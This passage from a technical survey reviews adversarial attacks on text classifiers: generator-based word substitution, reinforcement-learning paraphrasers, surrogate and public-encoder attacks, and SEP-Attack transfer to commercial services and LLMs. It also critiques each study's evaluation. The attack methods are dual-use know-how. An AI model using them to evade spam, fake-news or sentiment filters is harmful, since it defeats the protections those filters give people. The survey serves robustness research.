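| Label smoothing | 77.8% | 70.4% | 80.3 | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Smoothing and counter-fitting | 66.5% | 86.7% | 79.9 | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Smoothing, counter-fitting and copy mask | 70.9% | 83.8% | 85.7 | 68% | 30% | 2% |

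Label smoothing produced the largest improvement in sentiment and also removed most of the bias. This may be because the generator no longer gained much by pushing negative reviews further past the decision boundary. Xu and colleagues found little benefit in adding the balanced loss to the later versions, so they left it out of the final generator.

The copy mask mainly improved the wording. It also risks reversing the sentiment, because the generator replaces the words with the highest weights, which tend to be polarity words such as "awesome" and "bad". The annotators nevertheless found fewer reversals with the mask, though they could not confirm the original sentiment in about a third of the final generator's examples.

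### Results on Yelp reviews

Xu and colleagues used Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. They counted four and five stars as positive and one and two stars as negative, excluded three-star reviews, and balanced the two classes. This gave 407,298 training reviews and 22,608 test reviews. On unchanged test reviews, accuracy was 96.8% for the LSTM, 94.3% for a CNN and 97.0% for BERT.

They compared the final generator with HotFlip, TextFooler and TYC, an older attack that uses gradients to replace words one at a time. To compare the quality of the examples fairly, they adjusted all the attacks to about the same strength. The table shows the middle of three strength levels, with the LSTM as the target. The fluency score is based on the probability XLNet assigns to the changed review, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

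| Attack | Accuracy under attack | BLEU | Sentence similarity | Fluency | BERT's accuracy on the same examples | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 | −20.7 | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | −7.8 | 91.7% | 0.3 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | −2.9 | 92.8% | 1.0 |
| Generator | 77.1% | 83.5 | 74.6 | −5.6 | 92.6% | 0.03 |

The generator's main advantage is speed. TextFooler's examples were closer to the originals and more fluent, and they reduced the LSTM's accuracy more. The times exclude training, so the generator saves time overall only when it attacks many reviews. If training took ten hours, for example, the generator would take less total time than TextFooler after about 37,000 reviews and less than HotFlip after about 133,000.

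Crowd workers rated examples from the three better attacks. For each attack and level of strength, Xu and colleagues drew 50 examples that had fooled the classifier, half of them originally positive. The workers found TextFooler's examples the most natural and the most similar to the originals, but the generator's examples most often kept the original sentiment. HotFlip did worst. In one negative review it replaced "hard" with "ginko", while the generator replaced "avoid" with "canceling". With 50 examples, a share of around 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so small differences between attacks could be due to chance.

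The examples transferred poorly to BERT, although both classifiers had been trained on the same data. BERT's accuracy was 92.6% on the generator's examples and 97.0% on unchanged reviews. TYC's output was largely gibberish. Its examples appear to transfer much better, but BERT's errors on them are not evidence of good transfer, because a gibberish review no longer has a clear sentiment.

All these attacks were also much weaker than those in most other studies. An accuracy of 77.1% under attack corresponds to a success rate of only 20%. Xu and colleagues chose this range so that the examples would still make sense to annotators. From the weakest attack level to the strongest, the generator's similarity score fell by 16.5 points and TextFooler's by 6.1. The generator might therefore compare worse at the high success rates TextFooler is known for.

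They could not adjust TextFooler to bring the CNN's accuracy below 87.7%, whereas Jin and colleagues had used it to reduce a CNN's accuracy on IMDb to zero. The models and datasets differ, but a gap this large suggests that the settings in the comparison made TextFooler less effective.

### The updated classifier under attack

In the defence steps, the updated classifier learns from both original and generated reviews, and each generated review keeps the label of its original. Xu and colleagues compared this classifier with two others, one trained on HotFlip examples and one on TextFooler examples. All three are versions of the LSTM. For the defence, they used the generator without the copy mask, the version that had worked better in early tests.

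| Classifier | No attack | Under TYC | Under HotFlip | Under TextFooler | Under the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 96.8% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| Trained on HotFlip examples | 96.6% | 69.5% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 83.2% |
| Trained on TextFooler examples | 96.9% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| Trained with the generator | 97.2% | 76.0% | 97.1% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

The classifier trained with the generator had the highest accuracy in every column, and its accuracy on unchanged reviews rose slightly. Its accuracy rose by 21.8 percentage points under HotFlip but by only 2.9 under TextFooler, which still fooled it on about one in five of the reviews it had classified correctly.

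Some of the training labels were also wrong. The defence gives every generated example its original label, but annotators judged that this version of the generator reversed the sentiment of 8% of its examples and left another 28% unclear. The classifier may therefore learn to ignore some changes that reverse a review's sentiment.

### New attacks or replayed examples

The defence figures depend on whether researchers attack each defended classifier from scratch or replay examples made against the original classifier. Replayed examples are much easier to resist because they exploit the weaknesses of a different set of weights.

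Xiao and colleagues tested defended networks on AdvGAN images made to fool the undefended network. Adversarially trained versions of the Wide ResNet misclassified at most 20.8% of these images, compared with 99.3% for the undefended network. Xiao and colleagues call this a weaker threat model and use it to compare attacks. The test doesn't measure how the defended networks would perform against a generator trained to fool them.

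Xu and colleagues write that they attacked the retrained classifiers at test time, which suggests that they made new examples for each classifier. Some of the figures support this. Training on HotFlip examples reduced accuracy under HotFlip from 75.3% to 61.2%, and training on TextFooler examples raised accuracy under TextFooler by less than one point. If they had reused old examples, a classifier trained on the same kind of example should have done considerably better. Xu and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's poor replacements added noise to the training data.

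The 97.1% under HotFlip is harder to explain. If they ran HotFlip again, it found almost no new errors, although TextFooler found many without using the weights. In research on image defences, a gradient attack doing much worse than an attack that uses only scores is a warning sign that the defence may have made the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the errors. If they reused the earlier examples instead, HotFlip's odd replacements may not fool a classifier with different weights. Either way, the 76.5% under TextFooler is the better guide to the classifier's robustness.

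The 90.0% under the generator's own attack also warrants caution. A fair test would train a new generator against the finished classifier, but the description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether this happened. The training procedure never sets the updated classifier against a generator trained to fool it. In the attack steps, the generator learns to fool only the frozen copy. In the defence steps, the updated copy's own loss replaces the generator's adversarial loss, so the generator learns to produce examples that this copy classifies correctly.

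The experiment also covers only one dataset, of short Yelp reviews without three-star ratings. These reviews are unusually clear, as the 97% accuracy shows, and an attack could probably change the classification of mixed reviews more easily. Xu and colleagues expect their framework, apart from the counter-fitted embeddings, to suit other language tasks, but did not test this. The results show that a generator and a sentiment classifier can learn together, and that the attack is fast once the generator is trained. They don't show how the generator or classifier would perform on long reviews, or how well the defence would work for BERT.

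### Learning from scores instead of gradients

Several later generators don't need the target's weights. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained T5, a pretrained language model that could already paraphrase, with reinforcement learning. The generator writes a paraphrase, the target returns its probabilities, and the attacker converts them into a reward. The generator's weights then change in the direction

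(r − b) · ∇ log p(x′ | x)

where r is the reward, b is the average reward for that text, and p(x′ | x) is the probability of writing the paraphrase x′. If a paraphrase earns 0.40 when the average is 0.30, the generator becomes more likely to write it again. The attacker needs no gradient through the target or the choice of words, so score access is enough. The drawback is that these estimates vary a great deal between samples, and Roth and colleagues got very different results from repeated training runs.

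The generator's reward depends on how far the correct label's probability falls, but it is zero if the paraphrase breaks any of several rules. Separate models check whether the paraphrase contradicts the original, whether its meaning is close enough and whether it is acceptable English. A further penalty keeps the generator from moving too far from ordinary paraphrasing.

The generator wrote 48 paraphrases of each test sentence, and the attack succeeded if at least one passed the checks and changed the label. On Rotten Tomatoes it succeeded 85.5% of the time, up from 14.5% before the extra training. Under the same rules, TextFooler succeeded 67.7% of the time with 52 queries on average. The best search attack reached 93.9% but needed 976 queries.

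The generator also got high rewards without writing good paraphrases. It added phone numbers, repeated phrases, changed part of a sentence into French, and put "however" or "nonetheless" at the beginning or end. Roth and colleagues had to add rules against very short outputs and these linking words. In a small human check on financial news, 59% of the adversarial examples kept their original label, compared with 50% for the most successful search attack. The automatic rules had accepted all of them, so the reported success rates are too high.

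*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses rewards based on scores, but it trains a model to suggest replacement tokens instead of whole sentences. Training changes only about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million weights. The attack ranks tokens by the effect of deleting each one, as TextFooler does, and then tries the model's suggestions instead of a list of synonyms. It reduced BERT's accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, it changed the answer by replacing the final full stop with the letter "g". These results show that a generator can learn changes that no synonym list would contain, although they are not for sentiment classification.

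### Generators built on language models

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) avoids contact with the target model. It steers GPT-2, an older language model, with gradients from a surrogate model during text generation. GPT-2's weights stay fixed, and the only new part of the surrogate is a layer with about 1,000 weights. The attack keeps the first half of a text, generates a new second half and makes one attempt.

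The attack succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two datasets about sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two spam datasets. TextFooler scored zero on all four, but this is weak evidence against it because Na and colleagues allowed it at most ten queries, and it needs one query per word just to rank the words. Replacing the second half of a text is also a much larger change than swapping a few words. If the sensitive information was in that half, the new text may no longer contain any, and the classifier's changed answer would be correct.

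Other attackers use language models to write the altered text and let the target's answers guide them:

- *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) trains a language model on its most successful paraphrases, and then on pairs of its best and worst ones. The goal is to make one target model fail while other models still answer correctly, so poor transfer is an advantage here.
- *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has several language models work together to attack classifiers that are themselves language models and have had no training for the task.
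- *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares three ready-made language models with human attackers. The prompt contains the model's earlier attempts and the classifier's response to each, so the attacker doesn't have to train anything.

The table compares what five of these attacks need.

| Attack | What writes the changes | What guides it | Access to the target in preparation | Access during the attack |
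|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Autoencoder | Gradients through the target | Full model | None, apart from the LSTM used for the copy mask |
| Roth and colleagues | T5 paraphraser | Rewards from scores | Scores | 48 queries per text |
| Chen and colleagues | BERT with a small trained part | Rewards from scores | Scores | Scores, within 20 queries |
| Na and colleagues | GPT-2 | Gradients from a surrogate | None | None |
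| *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* | Ready-made language models | Feedback in the prompt | None | Feedback after each attempt |

The newer attacks therefore need less knowledge of the target, but most lack the 2021 generator's main advantage, the ability to attack without further queries.

Researchers have also continued to train attack and defence together. *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (2019), an image study, combined one generator for attacks with another for defence. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) applies joint training to detectors of machine-written text. Its attacker uses a surrogate model to find the important words, changes their embeddings, and converts them back into real words. The detector then trains on these examples, which the developer can produce without computing gradients through the detector.

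## Attacks through public encoders and surrogate models

An attacker who can't get a target model's weights may be able to get those of a related model. Developers build many classifiers on the same few public encoders, and classifiers trained for the same task often make similar mistakes. The attacker can therefore prepare adversarial examples on the related model, which they can query without limit, and use them on the target.

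In 2018, before similar work on text, Wang, Yao and colleagues attacked image classifiers that developers had built on public models. Frozen public layers are a weak point because the developer's own layers receive only their output, so the classifier must give the same label to any two inputs that produce the same output from the frozen layers. With images, an attacker can follow the gradient and adjust the pixels until the two outputs nearly match. Words can't be adjusted in this way, but in 2020 Pal and Tople looked for a way to exploit public text models.

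### Scoring words one at a time

The main targets were LSTM classifiers built on the public GloVe embeddings. The attacker has a limited number of queries and uses each one to get the target's class probabilities for a single word. The word's score is the difference between the two probabilities, and it counts towards the class with the higher one. If the target gives "awful" a probability of 0.96 for negative and 0.04 for positive, the word has a negative score of 0.92 and a positive score of zero.

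Adding up the scores of all the words in a review gives a rough prediction of the target's label. Suppose "awful" has a negative score of 0.92, "was" a negative score of 0.06, "soup" a negative score of 0.04 and "the" a positive score of 0.02. "The soup was awful." then totals 1.02 for negative and 0.02 for positive. Pal and Tople also divide each total by the share of the vocabulary that leans towards that class, because otherwise the class with more words would have an advantage.

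Their fake-news classifier has a vocabulary of 43,348 words, so scoring every word would take 43,348 queries. The attacker instead scores about 1,000 of the most common words and trains a surrogate model to predict the rest. The surrogate starts from the GloVe embeddings, so if "awful" and "dreadful" have similar embeddings and the target gives "awful" a high negative score, the surrogate will predict one for "dreadful" too.

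To alter a review, the attacker goes through these steps:

1. Rank the words by their score for the current label.
2. Take the highest-scoring word and find its 20 nearest neighbours in the GloVe table.
3. Keep only neighbours with the same part of speech, which must be noun, verb, adjective or adverb.
4. Choose the neighbour with the highest score for the label the attacker wants, and use it unless it scores lower than the original word.
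5. Move on to the next word, and stop after changing a fifth of the text.

In the soup review, the attacker might replace "awful" with "unreal" if "unreal" has a positive score of 0.30. The totals become 0.10 for negative and 0.32 for positive, so the attacker expects the target to change its label. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, but this attacker never queries the target while altering a text, so it can't tell when to stop. In a 200-word review, the attack may replace up to 40 words.

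### Results on film reviews and news

Pal and Tople attacked 2,000 IMDb reviews, half of them positive. Against a classifier trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the attack succeeded on 95.9% of positive reviews and 97.5% of negative ones, or about 97% overall. Without dropout, the average was 95%. On fake news, the attack succeeded 80% of the time without dropout and 77% with it. Without dropout, it made the classifier label 89.3% of real articles as fake, but only 70.5% of fake ones as real. Pal and Tople attribute this gap to more words leaning towards "fake", which gives the attacker more replacements to choose from.

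The attack was weaker when the target had many classes. Pal and Tople tried to move posts about politics into each of five other newsgroup categories and succeeded 75% of the time on average, but only after widening the choice from 20 neighbours to 300. They moved every post into "recreation" but only 3% into "computer", because few words close to political terms are associated with computing. With 20 narrower categories, the average success rate was 41%. A two-class sentiment model is easier to attack in this respect, since every error gives the attacker the desired label.

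The 97% on IMDb equals the published result of a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which had unlimited queries and took 43 seconds per example, compared with 7 for Pal and Tople's attack. The comparison with earlier attacks doesn't establish Pal and Tople's conclusion that building on a public model makes a classifier more vulnerable, because those attacks targeted other classifiers, and Pal and Tople did not run their own attack on an LSTM trained without GloVe. Their news results also include articles from the training data, since they attacked 2,000 articles and the test set has only 1,000.

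Pal and Tople did not ask readers whether the altered reviews kept their labels. There is a considerable risk that some did not, because ordinary GloVe embeddings can place opposites close together and the attacker picks whichever neighbour leans furthest towards the wrong label. A reader could easily take "The soup was unreal" as praise. The published examples are mixed. One turns "terrible plot" into "unspeakable assassination", which makes little sense but still sounds hostile. Another changes "few" laughs in a comedy to "several", which removes one of the reviewer's complaints. The share of the 97% that are real errors is therefore unknown.

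### Why a worse surrogate gave a stronger attack

Fine-tuning the GloVe embeddings should protect the target because it makes them differ from the public ones. Pal and Tople compared fine-tuned and frozen embeddings on fake news, using 1,000 queries, 20 neighbours and a limit of 20% of the words.

| Measure | Frozen embeddings | Fine-tuned embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Target's clean accuracy | 95.1% | 95.4% |
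| Surrogate's accuracy on word scores | 89.3% | 62.4% |
| Articles labelled correctly by adding up the target's word scores | 85.8% | 97.4% |
| Attack success, real to fake | 75.3% | 89.3% |
| Attack success, fake to real | 54.1% | 70.5% |

Fine-tuning made the target harder to copy. The surrogate's accuracy of 62.4% was not far above the 52.5% it reached when Pal and Tople trained it on scores from a random, untrained classifier. Even 10,000 queries raised it only to 73.2%, compared with 95.5% for frozen embeddings. The attack still worked better on the fine-tuned classifier in both directions.

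The third row of the table suggests a reason. Its figures use scores taken directly from the target, so they show how much the classifier's decisions depend on individual words. Fine-tuning can move the embedding of a word such as "Wikileaks", which is common in the fake articles, until the word alone signals "fake". With frozen embeddings, the LSTM has to rely more on combinations of words. A classifier that relies on single words is easier to attack by replacing single words. Pal and Tople give a similar explanation, that their examples exploit the importance of certain words to the target and not the GloVe vectors themselves.

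The surrogate's low accuracy may also matter less than it seems, because the attacker relies on it only for words they did not query. The attacker has exact scores for the 1,000 common words, which make up much of any article, and can use those scores to find words to remove. Replacing a word that strongly signals "fake" with almost any neighbour will lower the "fake" total, even if the surrogate has misjudged the neighbour.

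Attack results for other numbers of queries would help to separate these explanations, but Pal and Tople don't report them. If success on the fine-tuned classifier hardly changed between 100 and 10,000 queries, the surrogate would matter little. The comparison also covers only one task.

### Shortened and padded news articles

The word-score attack did not work on BERT, whose representation of a word depends on the words around it. Pal and Tople instead looked for other features that a BERT fake-news classifier might have learned by accident.

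In Pal and Tople's experiments, a BERT-based fake-news classifier learned to associate short texts with fake news. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, and 72% of the real articles in the training data filled that limit, compared with 45% of the fake ones. When Pal and Tople removed sentences from 100 real articles, accuracy on them fell from about 90% to 12%. Accuracy on 100 shortened fake articles rose to 100%.

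A shortened article counts as an adversarial example only if the perturbation set lets the attacker delete as much as they like. Shortening probably preserves the label, since a true report doesn't normally become false when it loses its last paragraphs, although removing a crucial qualification could make it misleading. But the change is large, and a reader who compared the two versions would notice it at once. The classifier would also get short genuine articles wrong without any attacker, so the result is better described as an easily exploited bias in the training data.

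The length attack would be less safe for sentiment, because cutting sentences can change the correct label. A restaurant review, for example, may praise the food in one sentence and complain about the service for the next four. The attack also doesn't use BERT's public weights, so anyone who could query the classifier with short and long articles could discover it.

Pal and Tople's second attack on BERT uses the public encoder. The developer had fine-tuned BERT with a very small step size, so the public version still produced nearly the same vectors as the target model. The attacker chooses a real article that the target labels correctly with high confidence, and adds its sentences one by one to a fake article. This moves the fake article's vector towards the real one's, much as an image attacker would adjust pixels. The target's accuracy on 100 fake articles fell from 100% to 61%.

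The added sentences also made the articles longer. Pal and Tople started with fake articles of under 200 tokens, which the classifier tended to label fake because they were short. Some or all of the 39-point drop could therefore come from length. A control that added the same number of sentences from other fake articles would have separated the effect of length from that of the sentences' content.

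### Transfer from one text model to another

In these attacks, the attacker has a component that the target also uses. Other attackers have only a separate classifier for the same task and rely on transfer, where adversarial examples made against one model also work on another.

How well an attack transfers can vary a great deal between targets. Chiramal and Soh used LIME, which alters a text many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's results to estimate how much each word contributed to its decision. They then replaced important words with WordNet synonyms and tried the new sentences on several public models. Their main test used a single negative text, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability.", and 12 versions that each changed one word.

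| Model | Versions that changed the label |
|---|---|
| BERT | 91% |
| Funnel | 33.3% |
| RoBERTa | 8.3% |
| DistilBERT | 0% |

Chiramal and Soh conclude that attacks transfer between these models because all of them use attention, the mechanism that relates every token to every other. Their results don't support this well. DistilBERT also uses attention and was trained to imitate BERT, yet none of the 12 versions fooled it. In another test, three versions fooled ELECTRA, but its probability for the wrong label was only 50.3% to 52.7%, so a slightly different model might have kept the correct one. The 12 versions are near-copies of a single text that isn't a film review, so the percentages can't serve as estimates of how often such attacks transfer.

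Attacks on images don't always transfer either, as AdvGAN's uneven results with surrogate models showed, but it is easier to search for image examples that transfer. Several image surrogates can take the same pixels as input, so an attacker can add up their gradients and change each pixel in the direction that harms most of them.

Text models may have different tokenizers, so one may treat "unwatchable" as a single token while another splits it into "un", "watch" and "able". The models' gradients then refer to different units, and the attacker can't simply add them. Replacing whole words avoids this because every model can tokenize the new text, but the attacker has to go back to trying one word at a time.

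A word-by-word search can also produce text that fools only the model it was run against. In the earlier TextFooler example, the attack stopped when "The broth was lousy." lowered the probability of "negative" to 0.47. A second classifier might put that probability at 0.55 and label the text correctly. After the label changes, an image attacker can keep pushing all the pixels in the same direction, up to the limit, to lower the correct label's probability further, but a text attacker may have run out of suitable synonyms.

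### How SEP-Attack looks for examples that transfer

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, try to reduce this overfitting by using four surrogates and producing many candidates for each text. The attacker combines the surrogates into one confidence score:

δ(x) = Σₙ wₙ · ( pₙ(y) − highest pₙ of any other label )

Here pₙ(y) is the probability that surrogate n assigns to the correct label y, and wₙ is that surrogate's weight. A lower score is better for the attacker. Suppose that for a negative review, one surrogate assigns probability 0.40 to negative and 0.60 to positive, a difference of −0.20, while another assigns 0.70 and 0.30, a difference of 0.40. The score is 0.10 with weights of 0.5 each and −0.14 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

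The attacker doesn't know which surrogate is most like the target, so Liu and colleagues run the search with four different sets of weights. They draw these from a large random collection with a determinantal point process, a sampling method that favours items that differ from one another. The method measures variety with a determinant, which is close to zero when the sets are similar. For two surrogates, the determinant is 1 for the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 0.08 for (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8).

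For each set of weights, the attacker ranks the words by the effect of deleting them and then replaces them with the synonyms that lower the combined score the most. The final text may differ from the original by at most 0.15, which appears to mean 15% of the words, but the attacker deliberately continues to 0.20. The attacker then tries restoring each original word, keeps the restoration that weakens the attack least, and repeats this until the text is back within the limit. In a 100-word review, this means changing about 20 words and restoring about five.

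Restoring words helps because the first ranking is unreliable. Deleting a word changes the context of all the others, and every replacement changes it again. SEP-Attack can re-evaluate each replacement once the others are in place, while TextFooler keeps its early replacements. The attacker repeats the procedure ten times per set of weights, which gives about 40 candidates.

The last step selects ten of these. For each candidate, the attacker makes a few neighbours by replacing the changed words with close synonyms, then averages the neighbours' confidence scores. Suppose candidate A scores −0.40 and its neighbours average 0.05, while candidate B scores −0.30 and its neighbours average −0.27. The attacker prefers B because A may depend on a quirk of the surrogates. B lies in a region of texts that fool them, so it is more likely to fool a model with slightly different decision boundaries.

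### Results of SEP-Attack

Liu and colleagues compared SEP-Attack with two earlier transfer attacks. One runs TextFooler on a group of surrogates, and the other, HAWR, learns general rules for replacing words. They also tested six attacks that query the target, with up to 100 queries per text. The table shows success rates against BERT on 500 texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | SEP-Attack | HAWR | TextFooler on surrogates | Best query attack |
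|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 70.2% | 38.0% | 19.1% | 63.1% |
| AG News | 58.8% | 22.4% | 12.7% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 45.9% |
| IMDb | 99.1% | 25.9% | 37.4% | 45.4% |

The three transfer attacks could each try ten texts on the target, and counted as successful if any of them worked. An attacker can do this by posting ten versions of a review, but a single attempt would succeed less often. The limit of 100 queries also put the other attacks at a disadvantage. TextFooler succeeded on only 7.1% of IMDb reviews under this limit, although it had been highly effective in 2019 with about 1,100 queries per review. The results show that SEP-Attack is strong when queries are scarce, but they don't establish that it beats an attacker with unlimited queries.

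The surrogates were also good substitutes for the target models. Those used against BERT included its close relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa, and all the models were classifiers for the same dataset. Commercial services are a harder test because the attacker doesn't know their design or training data. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded 75.3% of the time against Google's sentiment service and 64.1% against Alibaba's. The best query attack succeeded 37.1% of the time against Google's and 59.8% against Alibaba's. With so few reviews, the difference on Alibaba's service could be chance, but the difference on Google's is too large for that.

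The attack also worked on language models without a surrogate of similar size. Its success rate on Yelp was 65.0% against Llama 3 (8 billion weights), 72.9% against Mistral 7B and 64.4% against GPT-3.5. On AG News, it was between 32% and 42%. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Further tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that excess editing contributes more than the other two ideas. Raising the temporary limit from 0.175 to 0.200 increased success from 50.2% to 58.8% on AG News and from 86.7% to 93.0% on Yelp. Replacing the varied weights with random ones lowered success to 57.3% and 89.7%, while leaving out the neighbourhood step lowered it only to 58.4% and 92.7%. One table gives the full attack 99.1% on Yelp, which would make the neighbourhood step look much more useful. That figure is probably a copying error, because it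 matches the IMDb result and three other tables give 93.0% for Yelp.

The neighbourhood test may be too small to help. The number of nearby versions is 2% of the text's length, rounded up, so a 20-word sentence gets only one.

The near-perfect result on IMDb also depends on loose limits. A 15 per cent limit allows 30 changed words in a 200-word review, and Liu and colleagues report no human check of the labels. In one of their examples, an "engaging" story becomes an "implicate" story and "good" performances become "adequate" ones. Morris and colleagues greatly weakened TextFooler by setting stricter similarity limits, and such limits might also weaken SEP-Attack.

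### Surrogates for attackers who know even less

SEP-Attack still requires trained classifiers for the target's task. Several attacks from 2025 try to manage without them, or with data from elsewhere.

| Attack | What replaces the target | What the attacker learns from the target | Attempts per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and Tople's word scores | Score predictor built on the target's public embeddings | Probabilities for about 1,000 single words | One |
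| SEP-Attack | Four classifiers for the same task | Whether any of the ten attempts worked | Ten |
| Q-FAKER | GPT-2 with one added layer, trained on another dataset for the same task | Nothing | One |
| CEMA | Classifiers trained on groups of texts and the target's outputs | Outputs for about 100 texts | One |
| VDBA | Classifiers trained on groups of the texts under attack | Nothing | One |

*No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (Wang, Liang et al., 2025) assumes that the attacker has only the texts they want to alter. Its attack, VDBA, uses a public language model to turn these texts into vectors, sorts them into two clusters, and trains a surrogate model to tell the clusters apart. This assumes that the clusters will reflect some broad distinction, such as pleasant and unpleasant, and that altering a text so the surrogate assigns it to the other cluster will also change the target model's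 more specific label.

The attack then splits each cluster again to train further surrogates, eight in all, and runs five existing attacks against each. It discards any of the 40 resulting texts that differ too much from the original or barely change the surrogate's probability, and submits the best of the rest. Wang and colleagues prove that with enough surrogates, at least one is almost certain to be a good match. But they assume that the surrogates' success rates are independent, which is unlikely when all of them learn from the same texts. The attacker also still has to choose the right surrogate without feedback.

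VDBA changed the label of 52.1% of texts for DistilBERT and 45.0% for RoBERTa on SST-5, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with five classes from very negative to very positive. On a dataset of six emotions, it changed 43.2% and 42.1% of labels, respectively. Against GPT-4o, it changed 35.4% on SST-5 and 27.7% on the emotion dataset.

These rates are hard to interpret. The paper doesn't report whether they exclude texts the target had already misclassified, and five-class sentiment models misclassify many. Moving a review from "very positive" to "positive" is also easier than turning it negative. In one test, Wang and colleagues used SST-5 texts to attack target models trained on other label sets. The success rate was 33.8% with three sentiment labels and 85.7% with 28 emotion labels. A low-information attack on an ordinary two-class review model might do much worse than the headline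 figures.

VDBA still succeeded 45.3% of the time against DistilBERT on SST-5 when it had only five texts instead of 2,210. A surrogate can learn very little about sentiment from five reviews, which suggests that much of the success may come from changing any words at all rather than from identifying which changes matter. Comparing VDBA with random synonym replacement at the same rate would test this, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

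*Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents CEMA, a related attack with a random baseline, which targets systems that classify and translate the same text. The attacker sends about 100 texts to the target and joins each text's vector to the vectors of the target's outputs. As in VDBA, the attacker then sorts the joined vectors into two clusters and trains a surrogate on them. To choose between candidate adversarial texts, the attacker trains several more surrogates, each on a random 80% of the data, and selects the text that fools the most surrogates.

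On SST-5, CEMA succeeded on 38.6% of texts against GPT-4o and 37.1% against Claude 3.5. Deleting the last letter from a random 40% of the words succeeded on 15.3% and 16.3%, respectively. CEMA therefore does more than cause random damage, but an attack with no information would have to beat the success rate of random damage alone. CEMA's 100 queries also seem to add little. Against GPT-4o, it did only 3.2 percentage points better than VDBA on SST-5 and 4.4 points on emotions, although the two experiments did not use identical prompts.

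In Q-FAKER, the attacker knows the target's task and trains a surrogate on a different dataset for the same task. For instance, to attack a spam filter trained on the Enron emails, Na and colleagues trained the surrogate on another collection of spam. This tests transfer more strictly than training both models on the same texts. Q-FAKER's adversarial examples worked about as well on most other pretrained models as on BERT, whereas those of an earlier attack, CT-GAT, were less effective on every other model. Q-FAKER's examples may transfer because it generates fluent new text for the second half of a message without fitting individual words to one classifier.

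Na and colleagues asked four people to judge 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets, to check whether the altered messages kept their labels. On the dataset about sensitive information, the readers' accuracy was 84% for the originals and 82% for the altered versions. On one of the spam datasets, it fell from 97% to 94%. Most of the altered texts therefore seem to have kept their labels. However, Na and colleagues did not test Q-FAKER on sentiment, and deciding whether a reviewer liked a film requires more detail than deciding whether a message is spam.

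## Whether sentiment models are easier to fool than image models

Attacks within the usual pixel limit can reduce a conventionally trained image classifier's accuracy to 0%, while TextFooler, under strict limits on changes in meaning, fooled BERT on only 5% to 14% of reviews. Unless the attackers were equally strong, could make changes of comparable size and faced comparable tasks, these figures do not show that text classifiers resist attack better than image classifiers.

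### Optimised pixels and prepared edits

*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) tested an image model and a text model side by side. The image model was a small CNN for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The text model was a DistilBERT classifier that separates spam text messages from ordinary ones. Both had nearly 99% accuracy on unchanged inputs. The table shows the CNN's accuracy under attack. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

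| ε | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 98.63% | 98.63% |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% |

For the spam filter, Hummel and colleagues applied a short, prepared series of edits to a few spam messages. They replaced some letters with digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", then added stray spaces and finally a polite phrase such as "Thanks for your time." None of the messages they show went from spam to ordinary. The filter had missed one of them in its original form, but the digits raised its spam probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Hummel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of data.

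However, the two attackers were far from equal. PGD computed 20 gradients for each picture, whereas the text attacker ignored the classifier's output and would have made the same edits against any filter. Hummel and colleagues acknowledge that they left out automated search, and they don't claim that DistilBERT is robust in general. They also don't report a matching image test, in which every digit would have received noise chosen in advance.

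Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, measured how much a search adds to an attack on text. They changed texts first at random and then with a greedy search.

| Task and classifier | Unchanged | Random changes | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails, LSTM | 99.1% | 98.6% | 39.8% |
| Spam emails, CNN | 99.7% | 99.6% | 64.5% |
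| Yelp reviews, LSTM | 94.7% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Yelp reviews, CNN | 94.2% | 94.7% | 34.5% |

The search replaced about 10% of the words on average. Testing with random changes alone would have made all four classifiers look almost perfectly robust. The DistilBERT result is comparable to the results from random changes, so it gives no reason to expect the filter to withstand a search.

### Comparing a pixel budget with a word budget

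The result for the digits depends just as much on the size of the permitted change. An ε of 0.02 is about five brightness levels out of 255, and at that limit PGD lowered the CNN's accuracy by only one percentage point. An ε of 0.30 is about 77 levels, which anyone would notice. People can still read the digits because the strokes are nearly white on a black background. But a change that large could ruin an ordinary photograph, so limits must differ even between image datasets.

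Kuleshov and colleagues propose a definition that covers both pictures and discrete inputs such as text. An input x′ is an adversarial version of x if

f(x′) = y′  and  d(x, x′) ≤ γ

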